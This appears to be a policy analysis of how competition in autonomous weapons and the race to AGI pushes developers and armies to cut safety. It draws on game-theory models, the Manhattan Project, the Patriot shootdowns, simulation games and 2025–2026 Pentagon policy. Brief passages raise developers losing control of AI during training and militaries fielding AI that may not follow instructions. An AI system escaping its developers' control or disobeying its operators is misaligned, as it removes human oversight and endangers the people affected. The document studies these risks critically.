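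*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models two states competing to deploy a risky technology, such as drone swarms or cyberweapons. The first state to deploy it successfully gains a decisive military or political advantage, but a failed attempt may cause a disaster for both. Competition over weapons therefore doesn't always resemble a long race with risks mainly to one side.

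Each state's knowledge of the technology can be basic, advanced or complete, and it improves by chance over time. A state can wait, or it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. A state with advanced knowledge can also deploy a basic version, which is less likely to win but which the state understands better. A state with complete knowledge never causes a disaster. As in Armstrong's model, when enmity is high, losing to a rival is nearly as bad as a disaster.

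A close race can be safer than an unequal one, because the state that is behind is sometimes the more dangerous one. In one of the paper's examples, deploying the basic version has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster if a state has only basic knowledge, but a 1 per cent chance if it has advanced knowledge. If enmity is high and the basic version has a good chance of success, the state that is behind deploys it immediately, at the higher risk. If that state catches up first, it deploys the same version at the lower risk.

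If enmity is low or the basic version rarely works, however, the state that is behind prefers to wait, and the danger rises when it catches up. This is closer to Armstrong's model, in which a smaller lead makes the leader less safe.

Stafford and colleagues apply this to autonomous weapons. If either the United States or China led in the technology and relations between them worsened, the other might deploy its most advanced weapon before it knew how to make it safe. Other countries could in theory reduce the danger by helping the trailing country catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that its rival gave up. The researchers think it may be better to reduce the enmity between the two, which is sensible because it is hard to tell when a country that is falling behind will give up rather than gamble.

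They also find that making a powerful weapon somewhat safer can increase the overall danger. In an example with low enmity, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if the chance that it causes a disaster is below about 17 per cent. If the chance is above about 20 per cent, neither state deploys anything while one is behind, and both deploy the basic version if they draw level. Reducing the chance from 21 to 16 per cent makes a disaster more likely overall, because both states start deploying the most powerful version they can. Reducing it from 16 to 2 per cent would make a disaster less likely, because the states would deploy the same versions as before.

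Safety improvements could increase the overall danger from weapons that attack without a person's approval, by making states more willing to use them. Stafford and colleagues wrote in 2022 that major military powers had refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons because they feared horrific mistakes. Better target recognition might persuade these powers that the weapons were safe enough, even if serious risks remained. This effect weakens as enmity rises, because hostile states are more willing to use a dangerous weapon anyway, so making it safer is more likely to reduce the danger.

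The main results also hold if a disaster harms only the state that caused it. A state then still takes risks to win the prize, but it no longer has a reason to deploy first to prevent its rival from causing a disaster. As an example of the harm an armed force may accept, Stafford and colleagues cite aviation accidents in the United States, which killed more than 15,000 people during the Second World War, when the American military was rapidly modernising its aircraft.

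*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), a later paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, presents a related model of races between states. It finds that a race is usually more dangerous when it is "decisive", meaning that a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. A drone that flies slightly further than a rival's will rarely decide a war, but a slightly better system for finding missile submarines might.

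They also compare a race in which states know each other's capabilities with one in which each state knows only its own. A state that learns it is far ahead or far behind competes less hard, while a state that learns the race is close cuts safety drastically. Openness therefore reduces the risk in most races but increases it in highly decisive ones. This may help explain why the results on openness are so mixed across models of a race to AGI.

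### When harm stays close to home

Many companies keep safety procedures because their own failures would ruin them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in the field. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was a cause of these companies' success or failure, though they are generalising from a few companies.

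TikTok's success put pressure on rival social media companies to rely more heavily on algorithms that recommend videos and posts. Critics blame these algorithms for many social problems, but it is hard to prove that a particular algorithm harmed a particular person. A car crash is much easier to trace to the car's maker. The public also now expects car makers to be responsible for safety, which it did not in the early decades of the car.

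Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI arms races may happen in particular industries, and that each industry needs its own rules. They see no straightforward reason to expect countries to race each other by cutting safety, because a country that allows careless uses of AI will mostly suffer the accidents itself. They compare AI with nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, and people's fear of accidents near their homes held the nuclear power industry back in many places.

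This argument is about the use of AI, not the development of new models. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that talk of a race between the United States and China has focused on developing models. They also consider it speculative that AI might cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. Careful adoption of chatbots by hospitals and banks does not address the concern that a developer could lose control of its AI during training.

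Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their argument, though they call it an area of concern. Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, takes up this exception in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (2026). He argues that much of the harm from armed forces' mistakes falls on other people. Taxpayers pay for weapons that do not work, and soldiers and civilians suffer when a working weapon hits the wrong target. Secrecy makes this worse because outsiders often can't find out whether a system failed.

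Software that makes no mistakes may still shift harm onto civilians. The laws of war require commanders to weigh the civilian harm they expect from an attack against its military advantage, but commanders make this judgement separately for each attack. According to Sullivan, AI tools helped the Israeli military increase the number of targets it identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. Total civilian deaths could rise enormously even if every strike were lawful.

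Sullivan includes soldiers among those harmed by an army's mistakes, but an army needs its soldiers to fight, and their families can complain to politicians. An army is therefore likely to test more thoroughly for faults that endanger its own crews than for faults that endanger foreign civilians.

### The same temptation in both races

The two races can tempt competitors to cut safety for different reasons. Suppose that cutting safety adds 0.2 to a competitor's chance of winning a prize worth 100, and 0.1 to the chance of an accident that causes a loss of 300. The competitor's expected winnings then rise by 20, and expected accident losses rise by 30.

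In the narrow race, the loss is divided between the competitor and other people. Cutting safety is not worthwhile if the competitor bears the full loss of 30, but it is worthwhile if the competitor bears only half, or 15. The competitor breaks even when it bears two-thirds of the loss, or 20, which equals its gain from cutting safety.

In the broad race, the accident is a catastrophe in which every competitor loses 300, so nobody can pass the loss on to someone else. But a competitor's own carelessness makes no difference if a rival causes the same catastrophe anyway. If there is a 50 per cent chance of this, the expected loss from the competitor's carelessness falls from 30 to 15. Cutting safety is worthwhile when that chance is more than one-third.

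| Situation | Expected gain from cutting safety | Expected cost to the competitor | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow race, competitor bears 90% of the loss** | 20 | 27 | No |
| **Narrow race, competitor bears 20% of the loss** | 20 | 6 | Yes |
| **Broad race, 10% chance that a rival causes the catastrophe** | 20 | 27 | No |
| **Broad race, 50% chance that a rival causes the catastrophe** | 20 | 15 | Yes |

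The first row might describe an army whose faulty drones mostly kill its own soldiers, and the second an army whose drones mostly kill foreign civilians. The last two rows could describe the same AGI developer before and after it stops trusting its rivals. An army can become more careful if a court makes it pay compensation. Compensation would not help much in the broad race, because the developer already suffers the whole loss and instead needs evidence that its rivals are being careful.

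The example gives both races the same prize, although the prize for AGI may be far larger. If the prize were worth 200, cutting safety would gain the competitor 40 on average and be worthwhile in all four rows. The example also involves a single decision, so nobody can retaliate later, and it assumes that a competitor's carelessness doesn't make its rivals more careless. If it did, cutting safety would benefit the competitor less than the table suggests.

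The most important simplification is that the winner of the broad race keeps the prize even if there is a catastrophe, which could be true if the world survives it. But if the catastrophe destroyed the prize, a reckless rival would reduce the expected gain from cutting safety as well as the expected cost. With these numbers, cutting safety would then not be worthwhile, however reckless the rival was. In Tan's "suicide region", the winner also loses the prize in a catastrophe, but a player that deploys first replaces its rival's danger instead of adding to it.

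These results all depend on how soon the race will end, how large the prize is and who bears the loss, not on how many tasks the AI can perform. Breadth may affect all three factors, but a narrow race can also have a large final prize. Han and colleagues mention the race for a Covid-19 vaccine, whose winner could gain money and political influence from a single product. A company that sells general-purpose models may be in a long race if its customers can easily switch to a better model next year.

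### How war shortens a narrow race

In peacetime, an army can expect to develop many more generations of drones. An army fighting a war it may lose within months has few rounds left, and the prize is national survival. In Han's model, this is like cutting the race from 1,000,000 rounds to 100. If the chance of disaster is 0.6, safe developers do better in the long race and unsafe ones do better in the short race. An army could therefore have good reason to test a drone thoroughly before a war and skip those tests during it.

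War may also change who is harmed when a weapon fails. Sullivan describes a Ukrainian programme that lets foreign companies test weapons at the front without waiting months for permits. The companies can learn quickly by taking risks that fall mainly on Ukrainian soldiers and civilians. Ukraine may still be right to accept this, because a country under attack also loses lives while it waits for better-tested weapons.

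A long stalemate may restore some of the reasons for care, especially care for an army's own troops. A round in the model is a step in development, not a fixed length of time, so if engineers can improve a drone every two weeks, a two-year war has about 50 rounds. The maker of a faulty drone can lose the next order. Soldiers quickly find out when a drone fails to fly or attacks their own side, but they are less likely to notice rare faults or faults that harm people behind enemy lines.

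Even in peacetime, a government can behave as if the race were short. If it expects to fight within two years, it may think it has time for only one or two more generations of a major weapon. A rival that notices its haste may start to expect a war too.

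## Evidence from past arms races and simulation games

The models predict that competitors cut safety most when one large prize is near. Nobody has finished a race to AGI, so researchers can test this prediction only against older technologies and games in which people play the roles of governments and companies. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is comparable to the broad race because a single weapon seemed likely to decide a war, while the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, is a closer match for the narrow race.

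### The Manhattan Project

The United States started the Manhattan Project because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but it was mistaken. The German army concluded in 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and German physicists never built a working reactor. In late 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg that showed how far behind the Germans were. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project at about that time, but nearly everyone else stayed. The first test, codenamed Trinity, took place in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered. By then the target was Japan, which was not close to building a bomb.

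In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned his colleagues that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would heat more air and cause more fusion. This was an extreme case of shared risk. Hans Bethe estimated that the chance was very low (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). J. Robert Oppenheimer still took a train to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, and they decided they needed further experiments to confirm that it could not happen. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a remark, usually attributed to Compton, that it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. In Armstrong's model, someone who thought this would have an enmity below 1, even towards the Nazis.

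Bethe recalled in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Teller was soon convinced and gave the detailed calculation to Emil Konopinski. The calculation compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. The physicists called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. If the safety factor is 2, the air loses twice as much energy as it gains, and the burning dies out. They found that the loss always exceeded the gain, though by a smaller margin at higher temperatures. They had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they estimated it from the size of the nucleus. Their estimate turned out to be too high, so the real danger was even smaller than they had calculated.

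However, their report dates from 1946, a year after Trinity, and it ended by calling for more work. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction only in the 1950s, and for security reasons nobody told them directly why it mattered. The project took the danger seriously enough to calculate the risk, but it did not wait for the experiments that Oppenheimer and Compton had wanted. The project's physicists were right and had a good theoretical case. Developers of AGI have no comparable equation for whether they will lose control of it, so a decision not to wait would rest on weaker grounds.

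The project's record on smaller dangers was mixed. In 1945 the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, shortened the time that reactor fuel cooled before processing, to deliver plutonium sooner. This released more radioactive iodine, which drifted over farms whose owners knew nothing about it. The army gave people living near the Trinity site no warning of the test, mainly to keep it secret. These decisions fit the prediction that a competitor in a hurry will pass risks on to outsiders. But two Los Alamos physicists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died after careless experiments with the same plutonium core in August 1945 and May 1946. There was no need to hurry by then, because Japan had already announced its surrender.

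### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot's radar and computer track aircraft and missiles, and the system can fire at them automatically. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units fired at 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and three airmen died. The system had misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

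The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles but found three main faults behind the shootdowns:

- **Identification.** The electronic system that tells friendly aircraft from hostile ones "performed very poorly". It had done so in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- **Isolation.** Patriot batteries did not reliably receive what other radars and aircraft could see.
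- **Automation.** The operating procedure was largely automatic, and crews had learned to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but friendly flights over Iraq outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1.

The coalition flew 41,000 flights and had about 60 Patriot units, which created millions of possible encounters between a unit and a friendly aircraft. Even a tiny error rate could therefore kill someone. Operational trials had shown that the system sometimes misclassified targets, although such rare faults are easy to miss in testing. Patriot's developers did not fully correct the fault, and the information did not reach the people who trained the crews.

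John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains the history of its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017). It came from Safeguard, which was designed to intercept Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be little friendly traffic. When the army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told units not to use this mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot fired automatically at Iraqi Scud missiles and seemed to do well. The army grew confident, gave its crews less training and staffed the system with less experienced people. Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, which developers ignored. An investigator of the 2003 shootdowns later told him that the paper had predicted everything.

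The training that remained was also too narrow. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army acknowledged that crews had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and their skill at tracking aircraft had deteriorated. The army's board of inquiry criticized the use of "rote drills" in place of judgement. The crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide.

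After that accident, commanders kept launchers on standby so that somebody could check a target again before firing. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, meaning only to prepare them, but they were in automatic mode and one fired at once. With no real missile to track, the interceptor homed in on the F/A-18. The hurried safeguard failed because the people using it did not understand how it would interact with the machine.

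The competition between missiles and defences explains why Patriot needed an automatic mode, since people cannot keep up with a ballistic missile attack, but not why the army reduced training after winning a war. Hawley blames complacency and a procurement system that tracks schedules and budgets and leaves little time for redesign after testing. The risk to its own side's aircraft should in theory have made the army careful, but when it tested improved Patriot software in 2006, crews were again poorly trained and similar mistakes occurred. According to Hawley, the request to release the software mostly passed over these problems.

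Still, the military could correct course after the accidents. The air force took away Patriot's authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. This did little harm because Iraq happened to launch no more ballistic missiles, but it might have led to deaths if the launches had continued.

### Competition or ordinary failure?

Hawley calls the shootdowns "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that when the parts of a complicated system affect each other quickly, small faults combine in ways that nobody foresees, so serious accidents are bound to happen eventually. More hopeful researchers point to "high-reliability organizations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work with few accidents because their staff constantly check for problems.

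The political scientist Scott Sagan tested these two views on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of close calls and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted them better, even though nuclear weapons ought to favour the hopeful view, because everybody involved knows how bad an accident would be and no accident has ever set off a nuclear explosion. In one close call, during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm against sabotage. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order to launch nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer stopped them on the runway.

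The faulty wiring could have happened in any year, but the fighters carried nuclear weapons and stood ready to take off because of the crisis. Competition can therefore make accidents more likely without making anyone more careless. If an air force makes one serious error in every 1,000 risky operations, a crisis that increases the number of operations from 100 to 1,000 raises the expected number of errors from 0.1 to 1. If haste also doubles the error rate, the expected number rises to 2.

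Haste did sometimes lead people to break the rules. During the same crisis, officers at Malmstrom air base in Montana hurried their first Minuteman missiles into service and bypassed safeguards against an unauthorised launch. A far worse case occurred in the Soviet Union in October 1960. Managers under pressure to test a new missile before a national holiday let crews repair it while it was full of fuel, even though they were risking their own lives as well. It exploded on the pad and killed about 100 people, including the head of the Soviet missile forces.

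The lack of a pressing rival can also lead to neglect. In August 2007, an American bomber mistakenly carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed. Inquiries found that the air force had paid less attention to nuclear weapons since the end of the Cold War. A treaty ending the competition over autonomous weapons or the race to AGI would therefore not remove the need for inspectors.

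The historical evidence suggests that competition adds to failures that organisations would have anyway, but it can't show how much. There are few cases, and none can be compared with the same people doing the same work without a rival. Programmes that had accidents also attract more investigation than those that had none. Hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. The army's board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case because he had not stopped the missile in flight, but Hawley thinks the board could see this only because it knew what had happened. Trinity could lead to the opposite mistake, because the gamble's success can make taking it look like good judgement.

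### Intelligence Rising

Simulation games let researchers observe a race more than once. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise about the race to "radically transformative AI", which includes AGI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the exercise's three senior facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

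Usually 8 to 12 players form four teams, two representing states and two representing technology companies. On each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions, such as signing a treaty or hacking a rival, and decides which AI research to pursue. Teams can keep these choices secret. The facilitator then reveals what happens. When a team builds the most advanced AI, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

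Companies in the game generally raced each other. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority in their own research. When all research was public, a race between companies almost always developed. Some teams signed agreements to slow down and then secretly broke them. States often backed their own country's companies, and a state that was losing sometimes used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, preferably after building trust over several years. Rushed agreements near the end of the game often failed.

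More than one team often reached advanced AI on the last turn. Each team then rolled separately for safety, and a single unsafe system was enough to cause a bad outcome. If each system had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, all of them would be safe 64 per cent of the time with two systems and 51 per cent of the time with three.

In the games, American companies and the American government tended to disagree about using AI in weapons, but they usually reached a deal that gave the company resources or a favourable policy. In this setting, at least, a company racing to build artificial general intelligence could be drawn into the autonomous weapons race because it wanted help to win the race it was already in.

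These findings are a useful list of things that could happen, but weak evidence of how often they would. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, which makes it unsurprising that governments usually fell behind. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied partly on memory. They also say that running the game made them more worried about races, which could mean that they learned something or that they persuaded themselves.

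The players were better informed than most people. At least 39 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so. But many players came from groups already concerned about the dangers of AI, and five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences. None of the players stood to lose a company, an election or a war. This could make them more reckless than real leaders, because a disaster in the game wouldn't hurt them, or more cautious, because they don't have investors demanding a product.

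### Wargames with autonomous weapons

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame that is closer to the narrow race. The game was set during a crisis in East Asia, in a world where the United States, its allies and China already used AI and autonomous systems widely. To show resolve, players changed how much autonomy their systems had, and the systems' speed led to escalation that nobody had intended.

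A player who shows resolve by giving weapons more freedom is weakening a safety procedure on purpose. The danger to both sides is part of the message, as it is when a driver in a game of chicken throws the steering wheel out of the window. In the previous section's models of arms makers, competitors cut safety only to gain speed or save money. But the wargame was about using weapons that states already had, so it did not test whether states would skip trials to field weapons sooner. Wong and colleagues recommended more games with other scenarios and, according to DefenceTalk's summary of their report, suggested studying past cases in which autonomous systems fired on friendly forces or civilians. The Patriot shootdowns are an obvious example.

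A later set of games is a reason not to generalise from one scenario. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran crisis games as a randomised trial, varying how far a rival great power had adopted AI. The rival's level of adoption made no observable difference to players' strategies, according to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. Players generally tried to combine several tools, such as diplomacy and economic pressure, whatever the level. The trial was about strategy in a crisis, so it does not show that AI competition leaves safety procedures unaffected, but it does suggest that habits formed by experience may matter more than a new technology.

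### Experiments on racing and safety

Laboratory experiments are better controlled but less realistic, and in many of them people compete in contests unrelated to AI. Fernández Domingos and Han summarise this research as showing that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win, or when more of the reward goes to the winner. This supports the prediction that a race with one dominant prize is more dangerous, though a participant who gambles with a cash reward is not endangering anyone else.

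The most direct test so far is an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han in which pairs of people, each playing a company, chose between safe and unsafe development. A player could earn at most 2.4 points per round, and the race lasted about nine rounds on average, so the 100-point prize for winning was worth far more than all the earlier income. The experiment therefore resembles a short race to one prize much more than a long competition to develop one drone after another.

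The clearest result is that players tended to copy an opponent's unsafe choices. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe development. The evidence that players cut safety when they fell behind is weaker, because the effect was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another that excluded players' first choices.

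Players responded modestly to their own risk, cutting safety somewhat more often when the maximum risk of a setback was 10 per cent than when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after the first results surprised them. The prize was also small, at only £2.

Every participant in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how people would have behaved without one. A setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, which leaves out the shared catastrophe people fear from AGI and the harm to civilians they fear from autonomous weapons. No game or experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare safety choices in narrow and broad races. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by offering one group a single large prize at the end and another group the same total in small rewards along the way, then varying whether an accident hurts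 the player, the opponent or a bystander.

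## How autonomous weapons programmes have treated safety

Armies' handling of their own weapons is more direct evidence than players' behaviour in games. The United States publishes the most about its programmes. Since 2025 its officials have shortened or weakened several checks on new weapons, often citing rivals. Ukraine and Russia hurry because they are at war. But no army wants a weapon that fails or hits its own side, and the US military and Ukrainian troops have both set aside systems that performed badly.

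### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

In July 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the armed forces to treat small drones as consumable, like ammunition, and complained that adversaries were making millions of cheap ones a year. He extended the push for speed to AI in general in a strategy that the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) issued on 9 January 2026. In it he ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins" (Department of War, 2026).

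The strategy mentions adversaries several times but never names China. It describes the race as driven by commercial AI from American companies. The broad race therefore puts pressure on the narrow one, because every new commercial model makes the army's existing software look outdated.

| Time allowed | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| **7 days** | An office that refuses a request for data justifies its refusal |
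| **30 days** | Each military department, command and agency picks at least three projects to speed up |
| **30 days after a model's public release** | AI suppliers make it possible for the military to deploy the model |
| **180 days** | Contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use" |
| **Six months** | Seven leading projects give their first demonstrations with users |
| **Every month** | Those projects report on how fast they are deploying AI |

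One of the seven projects, Swarm Forge, pairs elite combat units with technology companies to find, test and expand new ways of fighting with and against AI. Despite its name, the public description is not limited to drone swarms. Testing whether a tactic works is different from formally testing whether a weapon is safe.

Another project, Open Arsenal, is supposed to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". Taken literally, this would leave no time for a legal review. Even the Pentagon's fast-track reviews of weapons that shoot down drones can take about ten days. Hegseth may have meant only software changes to existing weapons, but these can also introduce faults.

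In a passage of the strategy headed "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth called for eliminating "blockers to" data sharing, test and evaluation, contracting and other things. The wording is ambiguous. It could mean removing whatever delays the tests, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", as though the tests themselves were one of the obstacles. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth repeated the point in a speech at SpaceX, saying that barriers in these areas would now count as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

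The Pentagon's "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly, can waive requirements that are not set by law. It cannot waive the realistic operational testing that Congress requires for major weapons before full production. Many other Pentagon safety procedures are only departmental policy, and the board might be able to waive some of them, although the strategy does not specify which.

Abou-Elias and Hartung (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, argue that the Pentagon now measures success by how fast it adopts technology, regardless of its reliability or performance. Their criticism is somewhat unfair, because the Pentagon also asks in its strategy for measures of "mission impact", and a weapon that rarely works has little impact. But a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses would hardly affect those measures, and careful testing is meant to find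 such faults.

### What "imperfect alignment" means

Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, "alignment" concerns a system's goals, so the sentence can look like permission to field weapons that may not follow instructions.

The strategy doesn't define the word, and elsewhere it uses "aligned" and "aligns" to describe agreement between policies. The sentence appears in a paragraph about how quickly the armed forces learn and adopt new tools, and that paragraph doesn't discuss the goals of an AI system. Hegseth therefore probably meant that people should act before every plan and office agrees. The technical meaning is still possible, since the next paragraph is about frontier models.

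The milder meaning is also concerning, because the offices that have yet to agree may include those that test weapons or review their legality. Still, the sentence is weak evidence that the Pentagon has decided to tolerate disobedient AI. The passage on blockers is better evidence of its attitude to safety procedures.

### Fewer independent testers

By then the Pentagon had cut the office that checks whether its weapons work. Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The director's office approves test plans for major weapons and reports the results to Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and stop using contractors. He said this would save about $300 million a year.

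The armed services carry out most of the tests themselves, so most testing can continue with a smaller office, but fewer independent people will read the plans and question the results. In the Patriot case, testers had seen the fault before the shootdowns, but others mishandled the information.

Hegseth justified the cut mainly by saying that the office duplicated other people's work, rather than by citing competition. The administration was also reducing staff throughout the government at the time. CNN reported that officials were unhappy about the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, Trump's proposed missile shield. A government that dislikes bureaucracy might have made the same cut without any foreign rival, although rivalry makes such a cut easier to defend.

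### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), allows them but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development, and senior officials must review them again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from these reviews, including defences that fire at incoming missiles under human supervision. The directive also requires weapons to show their operators what they are doing and to have clear procedures for switching functions off.

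The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore know little about how well the directive works. If officials rarely use a strict review, it could protect people less than a simple one used every time.

In June 2026 Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Trump complained of "undue bureaucracy" under earlier presidents and wrote that competitors were using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. His position resembles that of A in the prisoner's dilemma, who believes that B has already cut safety.

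But Trump's memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, orders "rigorous" testing and gives officials 120 days to submit standard test methods. It asks for plans for an AI test range as well. These orders could make weapons safer if the people carrying them out have enough staff and time.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth a week later to warn that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He feared that an enemy might trick a hastily deployed American weapon into killing people in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces.

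The deadline passed on 3 September, but officials were still revising the directive late that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which relays a Washington Post report. Nobody can yet judge whether the new version will weaken the reviews.

The new directive could cover more than the old one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. A House committee wants the directive to apply to mission planning as well, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Either change could extend the directive to software that proposes targets for people to approve. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the Senate's attempt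 to legislate, which followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the use of the company's models in autonomous weapons.

### A new command in a hurry

In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply the American armed forces with drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to start operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. If Congress does not pass the necessary laws, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

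A single headquarters could improve safety by collecting fault reports now scattered among the services. It could also make testing less independent, because officers whose success depends on fielding drones by a certain date would help decide whether the drones were ready. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that one task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests.

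The memorandum on counter-drone weapons shows that the Pentagon can save time without losing much safety. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services will not repeat a safety review of the same weapon for the same use unless a significant change creates a new risk. That is reasonable as long as somebody correctly recognises which changes are significant, since even a small update can matter a great deal in a weapon that depends on software.

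The same memorandum makes it easier for officials to approve a request than to refuse it, though they remain free to do either. An official who refuses has to explain the refusal in writing, and one who takes more than 30 days can expect a complaint to Hegseth's office.

The Pentagon has also tightened some rules on software written with AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 2026 a person has had to review and approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical software. AI-written code must also undergo the same or similar review and security testing as code written by people. A hidden fault in safety-critical software could disable American weapons or give an enemy access to them, so the Pentagon has its own interest in being careful here.

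### Autonomy in the war in Ukraine

Drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A pilot watching through the camera still steers most of these drones.

Jamming is the main reason for adding autonomy to drones. If the enemy blocks the radio link, the pilot loses control, often in the last few hundred metres, where the drone flies low and close to the jammer. Both sides therefore use software that steers the drone to complete the attack after the pilot has selected a target. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent.

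Some drones appear to go further. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and choose its own targets. Ukraine had examined captured parts, but it also had an interest in making Russian weapons sound alarming. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used only in select instances, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Ukrainian news site Glavcom, relaying the Washington Post, says that both sides rely increasingly on autonomous strike systems. Both reports can be true if "autonomous" sometimes includes drones that only finish an attack a person began.

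Jamming does not always lead to more autonomy. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands and cannot be jammed. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag, but it keeps a person in control until impact. Engineers chose the fibre because it worked, and the extra human control was a side effect.

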